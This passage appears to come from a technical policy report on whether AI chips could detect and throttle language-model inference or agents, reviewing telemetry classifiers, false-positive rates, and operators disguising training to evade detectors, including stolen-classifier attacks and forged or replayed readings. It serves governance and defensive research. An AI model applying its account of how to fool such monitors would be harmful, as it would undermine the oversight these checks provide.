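| Solving large systems of equations, as in engineering and chemistry | Large matrix multiplications, usually on 64-bit numbers | No |
| Weather forecasting from physics | Repeated updates to a grid, with little arithmetic per byte | No |
| Weather forecasting with a neural network | Forward passes over a map of the atmosphere | Yes |
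| Predicting a protein's structure, as AlphaFold does | Attention and matrix multiplications over the whole protein | Yes |
| Recommending products or videos | Scattered look-ups in very large tables, then small neural networks | Usually |
| Neural upscaling in games | A small neural network for every frame, in between graphics work | Yes |

The number format helps with the first row. Scientific programs often need 64-bit numbers, while language models work with 16 bits or fewer. But some equation solvers do most of their arithmetic in 16 bits and correct the errors afterwards, and a 64-bit multiplication can be built from many 8-bit ones. Both techniques are popular because AI chips are so fast at short formats. A chip that treated short formats as a sign of AI would therefore slow the scientific programs best adapted to the hardware.

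Recommendation systems and game upscaling should be easier to tell apart from language models. A recommendation system's look-ups resemble Ethash's scattered reads more than they resemble decode. Upscaling takes a few milliseconds per frame, in step with the game's frame rate, while other parts of the GPU draw the picture. Neither distinction is permanent. Some newer recommendation systems use transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and Nvidia's upscaler, DLSS, switched to one in 2025.

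Weather and protein models are harder for a chip to tell apart from language models. Huawei's Pangu-Weather is a transformer that processes the whole map at once, much as prefill processes a whole prompt, and then uses its own forecast as the starting point for the next one. Its computation is more like a language model's than like that of the physics-based forecasts it competes with. ProtGPT2, which designs new proteins, is closer still, because it has the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2 and writes a protein one token at a time. The chip would do the same operations in the same order for a text model of the same size. The main difference is in the values of the weights, and power readings and memory counters don't show what those values mean.

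Whether such a program counts as a false positive depends on the rule. A detector that flags a neural weather forecast is right if the rule slows all AI inference, but wrong if it slows only language models. If the rule slows only language models that write text, ProtGPT2 should run at full speed, and it is hard to see how a chip could make that exception by itself. Researchers have mostly avoided this problem so far. Gargiulo and Kulp compared 17 language models with 25 programs that did not involve AI, and their classifier had no category for other kinds of AI.

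A rule could use model size instead, since the most capable language models are far larger than ProtGPT2, which has fewer than a billion weights. In decode, the number of bytes a chip reads per step roughly indicates how many weights the model is using. But large models run on several chips at once, and each chip reads only its own share of the weights, so a chip running a small part of a very large model can look like one running all of a smaller model.

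### Can a chip tell an agent from a chatbot?

Agents' calls to language models typically have very long prompts and short outputs. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 761 million model calls from GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which writes and tests software for programmers. The median call had a prompt of 68,000 tokens and an output of 247, whereas earlier studies of text requests to language models had found medians of 750 and 105. The agent's own loop started 87 percent of the calls, and people started the rest. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found similar lengths, 70,026 tokens in and 188 out, on a platform that runs general-purpose agents on more than 10,000 GPUs.

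Smaller datasets show the same pattern. In *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026), conversations from a public chat log average 2.3 turns and about 1,400 tokens of input, while runs of a coding agent average 47 turns and 22,000 tokens. *TraceLab* (2026) also reports long contexts and short outputs for two other coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

An agent's enormous prompts do little to help a chip recognise it, because most of each prompt is text that the server has already processed, such as the agent's instructions, its earlier actions and the results. In the data of Zheng and colleagues, the median request had 98.1 percent of its input in the cache. For a prompt of 70,000 tokens, that leaves about 1,300 to process, a typical length for a chat prompt. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Claude Code with two open models on a pair of H100s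 and found that, with caching, decode took 91.0 to 98.6 percent of the models' running time. An agent's work on the accelerator is therefore mostly ordinary decode with a large KV cache.

The reuse itself might be a signal of agentic work. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) found that three of Microsoft's agentic services took 50 to 80 percent of their input from the cache, while its enterprise chat service took 27 percent. But reuse also depends on how the operator runs the service. When a request from the deep-research agent went to a different copy of the same model in the same region, reuse fell from 89 percent to 29 percent. A person who asks many questions about one long document would also produce high reuse.

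Pauses do not distinguish agents from chatbots either. An agent stops calling the model while it runs a tool, and a chatbot stops while its user reads and types. The median gap between calls was 8.4 seconds for Microsoft's deep-research agent and 7.9 seconds for chat. The gaps are similar partly because the chat service can also search and use tools, and software rather than users started about 60 percent of its model calls. Arya and colleagues call agency "a matter of degree", but they could measure the degree only where the logs recorded which calls began a new user turn. For one assistant that field was empty, so they could not measure its agency directly, even though they had the time and token counts of every call.

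An accelerator has much less information than those researchers had. When one agent stops to run a tool, the server keeps the chip busy with other users' requests. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the number of requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6 percent of its daytime level, but the GPUs' power draw stayed at 80 percent. If power draw follows a whole cluster's demand so loosely, it is unlikely to reveal that one agent among dozens of users has paused.

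A single chip may also handle only part of an agent's work. The average deep-research session at Microsoft used 4.5 separate deployments, each running a copy of some model, in three regions. The tools usually run somewhere else. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose model runs on a GPU server while its commands run in a sandbox on a physically separate machine. The accelerator does nothing when the agent deletes a file or sends an email. It later receives another prompt, which is the previous one with a little more text at the end. In five of the ten agent applications that Chang and colleagues tested, tools and other software took at least as much time as the model.

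The evidence would be better if a single agent had a chip to itself. The gaps between bursts of work would then show up in the power draw, and hundreds of short bursts with no pause long enough for a person to read anything would suggest that no person was involved. This pattern would not prove that the program was an agent, since a script that summarised a thousand documents one by one could look much the same. An operator could also hide the pattern by giving the chip other work in the gaps.

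A chip could therefore slow agents by slowing all language-model inference, but it could rarely distinguish them from other inference. A limit on agents alone would need information from the software that manages the requests.

### What a cloud provider sees

A cloud company that rents out accelerators has more information than any of its chips. It knows who the customer is, how many accelerators they have rented and for how long. It can also see whether those accelerators exchange data with each other, and whether they exchange it with ordinary servers where an agent's tools might be running. A chip can't detect whether it is one of eight chips or one of 80,000, which matters for a system-wide limit like Aguirre's.

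Even so, a provider is limited in what it can learn without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues say it could not currently verify, for example, what type of data a customer trained a model on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. It may often be just as hard to tell whether a rented machine is serving agents or chatbots.

A company that hosts the model itself and sells access to it can easily identify an agent. The Copilot records that Liu and colleagues used show the time and length of each call, the model's name and the tools that the agent used, and they link calls from the same session. This is enough to identify an agent without reading anyone's messages, since the records contain no prompts, outputs or source code. But the records come from the host's own software, so if the limit is supposed to restrain the host, someone else has to check that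 they are true.

### No fixed algorithm to look for

Nvidia's engineers knew exactly what Ethash had to do, down to the number of reads. An equally precise description of language-model inference would not stay accurate for long. Patel and Singh trace how developers have redesigned attention to save memory. In the original design, each attention "head" in a layer had its own keys and values. In the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, groups of heads share them. DeepSeek's models compress them, which shrinks the KV cache to roughly a tenth of its size in the original design. Each of these changes alters how much memory traffic a token causes.

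Developers also keep changing the number format. Language models now run with weights of 16, 8 or 4 bits, and converting a model takes little computation. One method can compress 175 billion weights to three or four bits each in a few GPU-hours. If the operator of the 8-billion-weight model stored each weight in four bits, the weights would take up 4 gigabytes. Decode for 128 users would then do 512 operations per weight byte, far above the A100's balance point.

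Mixture-of-experts models lower the ratio. They divide their feed-forward networks into many "experts" and send each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models Siavashi and colleagues measured, uses 8 of 128 experts per token. In a batch of 128 users, the average expert receives 8 tokens, so the chip does only about 8 operations per byte on the experts' weights in 16-bit format. The same 128 users can therefore produce a ratio of about 8, 128 or 512, depending on the model and format, which the operator might choose purely to save money.

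A detector would have to handle many of these variants at once. Copilot's users used at least 27 models in one week. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, two models each received about 9 percent of the requests, but one typically occupied 13 times as many GPUs as the other. Chips stay in use for years, so a detector built into the hardware would also have to handle models designed after the chip was made. Some existing designs already depart from the usual pattern. State-space models keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing KV cache, and diffusion language models refine many tokens together instead of writing them one at a time.

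These designs still have some features in common. Any model with billions of weights has to read them from memory repeatedly and use them in multiplications, and it runs through much the same sequence of layers each time. The 17 models that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded had 4 to 21 billion weights and included both ordinary and mixture-of-experts designs. Across these models, the fluctuations in power draw that came from AI work were mostly slower than 20,000 cycles per second. These regularities are too loose for a fixed rule like the one that could be written for Ethash, but a statistical classifier may be able to learn them from examples.

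## How accurately can classifiers sort honest workloads?

A classifier can identify AI training very reliably when the operator doesn't disguise the work. Two studies from 2026 reported accuracies of 97 and 98 percent, one using readings that Nvidia's chips already provide and the other using a probe on a power cable. But a throttle on inference needs a classifier that can tell language-model inference from permitted work, and neither study published an error rate for that.

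An early study, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), released records of processor use, memory use and temperature from a supercomputer and invited researchers to identify each job. The challenge was designed to help run large data centres efficiently, according to *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022), rather than to limit AI. The 3,430 labelled jobs all ran neural networks, of 26 types, and the task was to tell which type was running. A good score therefore did not show that a classifier could tell AI from other work.

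### Nine readings, once a second

Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari ran the largest of the 2026 studies, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine readings once a second: how busy the GPU and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Taking these readings does not measurably slow the chip.

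Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours in total, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 accelerator. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were neither, including scientific programs, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and idle chips. They disguised 421 of the training runs.

Their classifier works as follows:

1. It divides each recording into overlapping windows of 30 seconds.
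2. It calculates 166 features of each window, such as the average power draw, how much it varies and whether it rises and falls in a regular cycle.
3. It passes the features to a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and votes for a category.

The version meant for real use has one forest to separate AI from other work and a second to separate training from inference. The second forest ignores the absolute levels of power and memory use and relies on how the readings change over time. This makes it depend less on the particular chip or the size of the model.

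Patterns over time turned out to be necessary because arithmetic intensity alone doesn't reliably separate training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari also measured the intensity of 286 configurations that involved no training, most of them neural networks doing inference. The intensity of 101 of them (35 percent) fell within the range of training, and some prefill had almost the same intensity as training.

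The paper gives several accuracy figures, which cover different data:

| What the researchers tested | Disguised training included? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New runs, all data together | Yes | 98.2% |
| New runs, all nine GPU models in the training data | No | 100% |
| Runs on a GPU model missing from the training data | No | 99.8–100% |
| Programs missing from the training data | No | 97.6% on average |

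The 100 percent and 97.6 percent results are compatible if the higher one comes mainly from new runs of programs already in the classifier's training data. The 97.6 percent result is more relevant to a chip in general use, because customers will run programs that were not in that data. It is also an average, so the classifier may do much worse on a few programs.

The results on unfamiliar GPU models are impressive, although the paper gives 99.4 percent for the B200 in its text and 99.8 percent in its table. These results depended on training examples from eight other GPU models. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on a single consumer card, its accuracy on data-centre chips was often below 50 percent.

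In the test on all data together, the classifier caught 98.90 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else. All the disguised runs were training, so those false positives were honest programs. Without disguised runs in the data, the classifier made no errors on new runs. This suggests that a classifier that learns to detect training disguised as inference will sometimes flag honest users' inference too.

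### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a single signal, the current drawn by one H200, but sampled it millions of times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings: 510 of training and 170 of inference, both with the same 17 language models, and 250 of the 25 programs that did not involve AI. They also used a pair of random forests, with 30 features that mostly describe how the signal's energy is spread across frequencies.

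The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Each time, Gargiulo and Kulp tested it on language models they had left out of its training data. When they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only to about 95 percent.

Both the inference and the non-AI recordings were simpler than real work. The inference consisted of repeated forward passes over 512-token sequences, which resembles prefill, with no decode. The non-AI programs were small tests that each repeated one operation, such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices. A real application switches between many such operations as it runs. Two of the tests, softmax and layer normalisation, are operations that language models also use constantly.

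An outside test gave less encouraging results. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 with the same type of probe and tried Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers. The plain version, trained only on undisguised work, flagged 2.4 percent of honest prefill as training. The hardened version, whose training data also included disguised training workloads, flagged all of the honest prefill as training.

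The comparison is not exact, because Kimpson ran a far smaller language model, with 168 million weights, and the two sets of recordings differed in sampling rate and filtering. But prefill should have been the easiest kind of inference for these classifiers, since they had learned from recordings that resembled it. Kimpson notes that a user could not have worked out from either version which result to expect.

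Kimpson also trained a classifier of the same design on recordings from the monitored chip itself. It raised an alarm only when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows, so that a single odd reading would not trigger one. It still raised three false alarms in just under half an hour of honest decode, although they lasted only about 1 percent of that time. It raised none in more than eight hours of idling or in nearly an hour of non-AI work. Half an hour is too short to establish a reliable rate, but all the false alarms occurred during inference.

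### Why "not training" is the wrong category

Most of these studies were designed for enforcing limits on training, so they mainly tested whether a classifier could detect when a chip was training a model. Rahman and Tajdari's headline figures count both inference and non-AI work as "not training", so they do not show how often the classifier confused the two.

Their separate forest for telling AI from non-AI work is closer to what an inference throttle needs, but it puts all AI work in one class. The inference runs included image classification, speech recognition and image generation as well as language models. A rule that slowed only language models would need another classifier to separate them from the other AI programs.

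Gargiulo and Kulp treated inference and non-AI work as separate categories, but they published only overall scores, without a table showing which categories the classifier confused. Its 97 percent accuracy means roughly 32 errors in 930 recordings. Its macro-F1 score, which gives each category equal weight, was 0.955. By a rough calculation, these two scores are consistent with the classifier never confusing inference with non-AI work, but also with that confusion accounting for more than half of the errors. The distinction that matters most for an inference throttle could therefore be the easiest or the hardest in the study.

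*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined inference itself. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the system identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. It uses 24 performance counters, which a profiler records separately for each small program, or kernel, that the GPU runs. This gives much more detail than nine readings a second, but Rahman and Tajdari report that it adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to running time, so a one-second task would take 13 to 54 seconds. Running the profiler all the time would slow the chip far more than Nvidia's limiter slowed mining.

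Wave also addresses a narrower problem than recognising inference. The tests in its code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, check whether a language model is larger or smaller than a stated size. That could help enforce a rule that applied only to large models. But the chip in these tests is already running a language model, so they don't measure how often the method would mistake a weather forecast for one.

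None of these studies tested an agent, and none tested a classifier on the programs that are hardest to classify under a rule about language models, such as ProtGPT2. Rahman and Tajdari also did not test inference for many users at once, which is how companies normally serve language models.

### One correct flag in four

If restricted work is rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even when its error rate is low. Suppose a detector for restricted inference performed as well as Rahman and Tajdari's detector for training. It would catch 98.9 percent of restricted workloads and wrongly flag 3.06 percent of permitted ones. This assumption is generous, since nobody has shown that inference is as easy to detect.

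Suppose 100 of 10,000 workloads, or 1 percent, are restricted. The detector catches about 99 of them, but it also flags 3.06 percent of the 9,900 permitted workloads, or about 303. So 99 of the 402 flags are correct, or about one in four. The table gives the same calculation for other mixes of work.

| Share of workloads restricted | Restricted workloads missed | Permitted workloads slowed | Share of flags that are correct |
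|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 303 | 25% |
| 10% | 11 | 275 | 78% |
| 50% | 55 | 153 | 97% |
| 80% | 88 | 61 | 99% |

Which row applies depends on what the rule restricts and where the chips are. If a rule restricted all language-model inference, most of the work in a data centre that served chatbots would be restricted, and nearly every flag would be correct. On a university's supercomputer, or under a rule that restricted only a few unusually capable systems, the top row would be more realistic. For nine in ten flags to be correct in that row, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent, nearly 30 times lower than the rate in the study.

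Rahman and Tajdari got a much better result on their own data, where 97 percent of flags were correct, but more than 60 percent of their runs were training. The 97 percent figure would not carry over to a collection of chips where training is rare. They point out that a user can change the classifier's threshold without retraining it. A regulator might accept more false positives to miss less training, while a cloud company would probably prefer to flag fewer of its customers.

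One correct flag in four can be good enough if a flag only prompts an inquiry. An inspector could ask the operator what was running, look at the records and dismiss the three false positives. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to further checks but is not proof of a violation, since the operator may have a legitimate reason for it.

An automatic throttle has no such step, so the chip would slow the work as soon as the detector flagged it. Three of the four users it slowed would have done nothing wrong. Someone could hear their complaints afterwards, but by then a forecast might be late.

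A throttle would also have to make its decision repeatedly. The 3.06 percent applies to 30-second windows, and a day-long job contains 2,880 of them. If the errors were spread evenly, every permitted job would run slowly for about 44 minutes a day, which most users could tolerate, but if they were concentrated in a few programs, those programs would run slowly almost all the time.

There is good reason to expect the second pattern. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power draw of a whole data centre and looked for the cycle of a large training run, which repeats about once a second. Their method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute recordings of ordinary inference. But other workloads with a similar rhythm also triggered it. They mention non-AI programs that repeat a regular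 loop, and warn that servers doing only prefill, or a large batch of offline inference, may have such a rhythm too. The owner of such a program would trigger the detector every day, even if the detector's average false positive rate were very low. Requiring several flags in a row before acting would not help, because the program would produce those too.

Errors matter more when a job uses many chips. Kimpson and colleagues note that every step of a training run waits for the slowest GPU, and large simulations often have to wait in the same way. Suppose a permitted simulation runs on 100 accelerators, each with its own detector and a 3.06 percent chance of a false flag in any window. If the errors were independent, at least one chip would be running slowly 96 percent of the time, holding up the rest. In practice, detectors on chips doing the same work would tend to make the same errors, so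 the simulation would be slowed less often, but on many chips at once. A detector that judged the whole job would avoid some of this, but a single chip lacks the information to do so.

### How well would a detector age?

Rahman and Tajdari's 2026 study used rented A100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. If Nvidia had built a fixed detector into the A100, its engineers would have had no recordings of today's chatbots, coding agents, or scientific programs written since then to train it on.

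The test on programs missing from the training data gives a rough, probably optimistic estimate of how accurately a detector would sort new programs. The missing programs came from the same period as the rest, and the training data often included similar ones. Programs written five years later may differ much more.

Kimpson's results show that a detector can flag all of an honest workload it wasn't trained to recognise. Besides the classifiers, Kimpson tested a detector that learns only from recordings of work the operator has declared and flags anything that looks different. When its training data included decode, prefill and idling, this detector raised no false alarms in the half-hour of honest decode. When Kimpson left out prefill, the detector flagged every window of prefill. A classifier that followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design and was trained on new recordings also flagged all the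 prefill.

Recordings can go out of date even when the program stays the same. Kimpson trained simple detectors on about four minutes of decode from a single day. On average, they flagged 11 percent of the rest of the same run, but 29 percent of decode from other days. The main detector, which had examples from several days, stayed stable over the five-day experiment. A manufacturer would therefore need recordings from many chips under varied conditions. The experiment also gives little evidence of how a chip behaves after years of use.

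Regular updates would solve much of this problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was most accurate on programs it had examples of, and 117 GPU-hours of recordings is a small expense for a chipmaker or a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari released their code so that others could add new programs and look for weaknesses. Someone would still have to notice each new kind of program, record it on every type of chip and check that the updated detector had not started flagging other programs by mistake.

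The harder part is getting the update onto the chip. The chip has to accept a genuine new detector, reject a forged one and block a return to an old one. Nvidia's mining limiter failed on the last of these. Operators would have little reason to install an update that slowed their own work, so updates would have to be compulsory. For example, the chip could slow down when its detector expired. But whoever issued compulsory updates could also change which programs the chip restricted, years after its owner had bought it.

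## Does detection survive an operator who disguises the work?

Detectors can recognise AI training under most of the disguises researchers have tried, provided the operator can't tamper with the readings and doesn't know how the detector works. Against attackers who had studied the detector, the detection rate fell as low as 6 percent. Retraining the detector on similar attacks raised that minimum to only 43 percent for attacks it hadn't seen. These tests all involved disguised training. No published study appears to have tested disguised inference, which a detector would have to catch if it controlled a throttle on language models.

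### Five rounds of attack and defence

The broadest test is in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, where Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of evasion and detection. In each round they wrote programs that made training look like something else, checked how many the current classifier caught, and retrained it on the new examples. By the end they had 20 families of disguise.

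A new disguise often worked at first. The original classifier, which had learned only from undisguised work, caught 6 to 96 percent of the disguised training in the first round and 0 to 91 percent in the second, depending on the disguise. Once a classifier had learned from examples of a particular disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

In the more informative test, Rahman and Tajdari left one family of disguises at a time out of the classifier's training data, then tested the classifier on that family. On average it caught 95.2 percent, or 92.2 percent when they included disguises by an attacker who had studied the classifier. Disguises that spread training over several GPUs were the easiest to catch, with at least 99.6 percent detected. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the traffic between the chips, which gives the evader more to hide. But they tested at most eight GPUs in one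 machine, and did not test attackers who write their own low-level code for the chip.

These averages overstate the classifier's performance, because they count every family equally and an operator would pick the one that works best. Five of the 20 families got past the classifier more than 10 percent of the time. The best disguise by an attacker with no inside knowledge reduced detection to 59 percent.

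### An operator who knows the detector

In the fifth round, the attacker could examine the previous round's classifier in detail. Rahman and Tajdari call this a "disaster scenario", in which a developer has infiltrated the regulator and stolen its classifier. Some of the resulting disguises evaded that classifier up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on some of these disguises, the classifier caught 43 to 87 percent of the ones it hadn't seen.

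Something close to this scenario would be normal for a throttle inside a chip, because everyone who bought the chip would have a copy of the detector. Even if its code stayed secret, the operator could tell each result from whether the chip slowed down, and could keep adjusting a program until it ran at full speed. A regulator who collects readings remotely can keep the results private. The 92 to 95 percent averages are therefore too optimistic for a built-in detector. The 43 to 87 percent range may also be too optimistic, because the attacker in that test had studied the previous version of the classifier and not the retrained one.

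Retraining would help only if the defender had examples of the new disguise. In the study, the defender always had them, because the same two people acted as both attacker and defender. In practice, a disguise that works raises no alarm, and the operator has good reason to keep it secret. The defender would have to discover it another way and then install an updated detector on chips that customers already own.

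### Faster readings and longer observation

Better sensors make disguise harder. Gargiulo and Kulp also used their current probe to record four kinds of disguised training on each of their 17 language models. They trained a classifier on honest work and three of the disguises, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each disguise. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but the other only 48 to 88 percent of the time.

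They raised that figure to at least 98 percent by adding a rule that checks for the brief drop in power when training updates the model's weights. They set the rule's threshold so that it flagged none of their honest inference or non-AI recordings, but it produced some extra false alarms when they calibrated it on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

Hardening a detector against disguise can make it much worse for honest users. Kimpson tested both of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on three runs of training hidden alongside inference. The version trained without disguised examples missed one of the three completely. The hardened version caught all three, but it also flagged all of Kimpson's honest prefill as training.

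Watching for longer also helps. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a whole data centre's power draw and tested eight kinds of disguise. Only one hid training from their detector in more than a quarter of five-minute recordings, and its best form hid training in 73 percent of them. But a training run lasts for days, and small amounts of evidence from many recordings add up. Over 24 hours, the detector flagged 87 percent of the runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,000 runs. Watching for even longer would have caught few of the rest, because the evidence did not accumulate at all for 25 of the 200 simulated runs.

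Kimpson's other detector, which flags anything unlike the operator's declared work, produced the best results. It was given no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the recordings of each kind of disguise. In a continuous test it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the detector and did not include the kind that had worked best in the earlier studies. The best-hidden run also scored only slightly above the alarm threshold.

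This detector can also fail without anyone noticing. In one test, Kimpson set the threshold using a kind of declared work that the detector had not learned. The detector then missed all 188 episodes, but it also raised no alarms on honest work, so it would have appeared to be working. It also failed when training was mixed into the recordings of declared work. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness those recordings and later run some known training to check that the alarm still works.

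### Inference has no extra step to hide

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored". Training needs a forward pass, as inference does, and also a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation and energy as inference on the same tokens. An evader can spread this extra work out or do less training, but can't remove it and still train the model.

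This is a good reason to expect that hiding training will always carry some penalty, but it doesn't guarantee detection. The comparison holds for a fixed number of tokens, and the monitor has no count of the tokens the chip has processed. A chip that draws full power all day could be training on some amount of text or doing inference on three times as much. The energy used per operation also varies with the operator's choices, which is why *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly. In practice, the classifiers also rely on the rhythm of training and on the power drop at each weight update.

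None of this applies to inference, which has no backward pass or weight update to detect. If the rule permits programs like the protein-design model ProtGPT2, which does the same operations as a text model, an operator may need very little disguise.

Not all the penalties for disguising training carry over to inference either. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. Disguising inference might also slow it, for instance if the operator had to mix in other work. But the most effective disguise in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues did not reduce the number of tokens processed per second. Instead, the model learned less from each token, so it needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. A second form of this disguise, which hid training less well, needed 267 percent more. Both figures come from a small model with 30 million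 weights. This kind of penalty does not apply to inference, because a model that has finished training is no longer learning.

Inference could still be hard to disguise in some settings. Running a model with hundreds of billions of weights requires reading a large share of them from memory at each decode step, and an operator who wants that model's abilities can't avoid this. If a machine were only permitted to run fluid simulations, disguising a large language model as one might be slow and awkward. But an ordinary data centre permits much more varied work, and operators already change how they run their models for commercial reasons, so some disguises might take almost no extra effort.

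Kimpson came closest to testing this on inference, finding that the declared-work detector flagged all prefill when it had no recordings of prefill. This suggests that a detector can flag inference that differs from what the operator declared, even though inference has no backward pass to look for. But nobody had tried to disguise the prefill. The same detector also raised an alarm almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work, so a throttle that used it would slow everything the operator had not declared.

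### How good does the detector have to be?

A detector can miss some disguises, as long as it catches enough of them that an operator would do better to accept the throttle. If the operator cares only about average speed, a simple calculation shows how often the detector must catch a disguise.

Call full speed 1, and suppose the throttle slows restricted work to a fraction *c* of it. An operator who doesn't disguise the work runs at *c*. Disguise costs a fraction *p* of speed, so a disguised program runs at 1 − *p* if it fools the detector. The detector sees through the disguise with probability *d*, and the program then runs at *c*(1 − *p*), because the operator pays for the disguise and gets throttled as well. The average speed with disguise is:

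(1 − *d*)(1 − *p*) + *dc*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*(1 − *c*))

Disguise pays if this is greater than *c*. To deter it, the detection probability has to be at least:

*d* = (1 − *c*/(1 − *p*)) / (1 − *c*)

Suppose disguising restricted work slows it by 30 percent. If the throttle halves the speed of restricted work, a 57 percent or so chance of detecting disguised work is enough to deter disguise. If the throttle cuts the speed to a tenth, the required probability is about 95 percent. The table gives the required probability for other cases.

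| Speed left by the throttle | Disguise costs 10% | Disguise costs 30% | Disguise costs 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | None needed | None needed |
| 50% | 89% | 57% | None needed |
| 25% | 96% | 86% | 50% |
| 10% | 99% | 95% | 83% |

A harsher throttle therefore needs a better detector, because the operator has more to gain by escaping it. If a throttle cut speed to a tenth, even the 92 percent average for unfamiliar disguises would not be enough to make disguise unprofitable. A disguise that slowed the program by 30 percent would still leave it running at about 12 percent of full speed on average, compared with 10 percent for an undisguised program. A harsher throttle also hurts honest users more, because each false positive slows a permitted program to a tenth of its speed instead of half.

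The disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect reduced training speed by 34 to 69 percent on the four models for which they published figures. If a throttle halved speed, the disguise would be worth considering only on the model it slowed least, and even there a detection probability of about 48 percent would deter an operator from using it. If a throttle cut speed to a tenth, deterrence would require a detection probability of 75 to 94 percent, depending on the model. The hardened classifier, with a detection rate of 48 to 88 percent, would often fall short of this, but the version with the added rule would meet it.

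For inference, the main unknown is *p*. As the cost of disguise approaches zero, the detection probability needed to make disguise unprofitable approaches 100 percent, however mild the throttle.

The value of *d* also depends on how long a flag has consequences. If the chip slows down only for the five minutes that were flagged, *d* is the probability of detection in a single recording, which was 27 percent for the best disguise in the simulated data centre. If one flag slowed the chip for the rest of the day, *d* would be closer to the daily figure of 87 percent. This disguise needs 93 percent more computation, which is equivalent to losing 48 percent of speed. With a throttle that cut speed to a tenth, deterring it would therefore take about 90 percent detection, slightly more than the daily figure.

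The calculation favours the detector by assuming that an operator keeps using a disguise that has failed. A throttled operator can measure the drop in speed within moments, remove the disguise and run at *c*, the speed they would have had anyway. Their average speed is then (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*) + *dc*, ignoring the time it takes to notice. For any imperfect detector, this is greater than *c* whenever 1 − *p* is. The operator therefore loses nothing by trying a disguise if the only consequence of failure is the throttle that would have applied anyway.

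Deterrence would then require an additional penalty, such as a fine or a longer period at low speed. As a fraction of the output the chip could have produced at full speed in that period, the penalty for each failed attempt must be at least (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* − *c*)/*d*. With *p* at 0.3 and *c* at 0.1, that is about 7 percent if the detector catches 90 percent of disguises, and about 80 percent if it catches 43 percent. Honest users whose work the detector misclassified would also be penalised unless someone investigated first.

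### Who can trust the readings?

All the detection rates above assume that the chip's telemetry is genuine, but the operator normally controls the software that collects it. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. A better classifier would not help, because it would still receive the wrong data.

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their detector would need against an operator who owns the hardware:

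1. **Protected counters.** The detector has to read the chip's counters by a route that the operator's software can't alter.
2. **Signed reports.** If the readings go to an outside inspector, the chip has to sign them with a key built into the hardware. Each report also has to prove that it is new, so that the operator can't resend an old one.
3. **Verified monitoring software.** The hardware has to check that the detector is the approved one, because otherwise the operator could substitute a version that labels everything as permitted.

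A throttle that did all its detection inside the chip would not need to send readings anywhere, but it would still need the first and third protections. An inspector would also want a signed report confirming that the throttle was switched on.

Commercial AI chips do not yet have protected counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even Nvidia's H100 has no tamper-proof usage log, and that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant ways of reading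 the counters and attested monitoring firmware "do not yet exist".

Chips can already produce signed reports about the software they load, but not about how they are used. According to Ansari, the H100 has secret keys fused into it at manufacture, checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, and can attest to its configuration. Attestation at first worked only for single GPUs, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it on machines with several of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, including encrypted links between them. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. This can show that the approved software is present, but if that software can run any model, the report doesn't identify which one the operator later chose.

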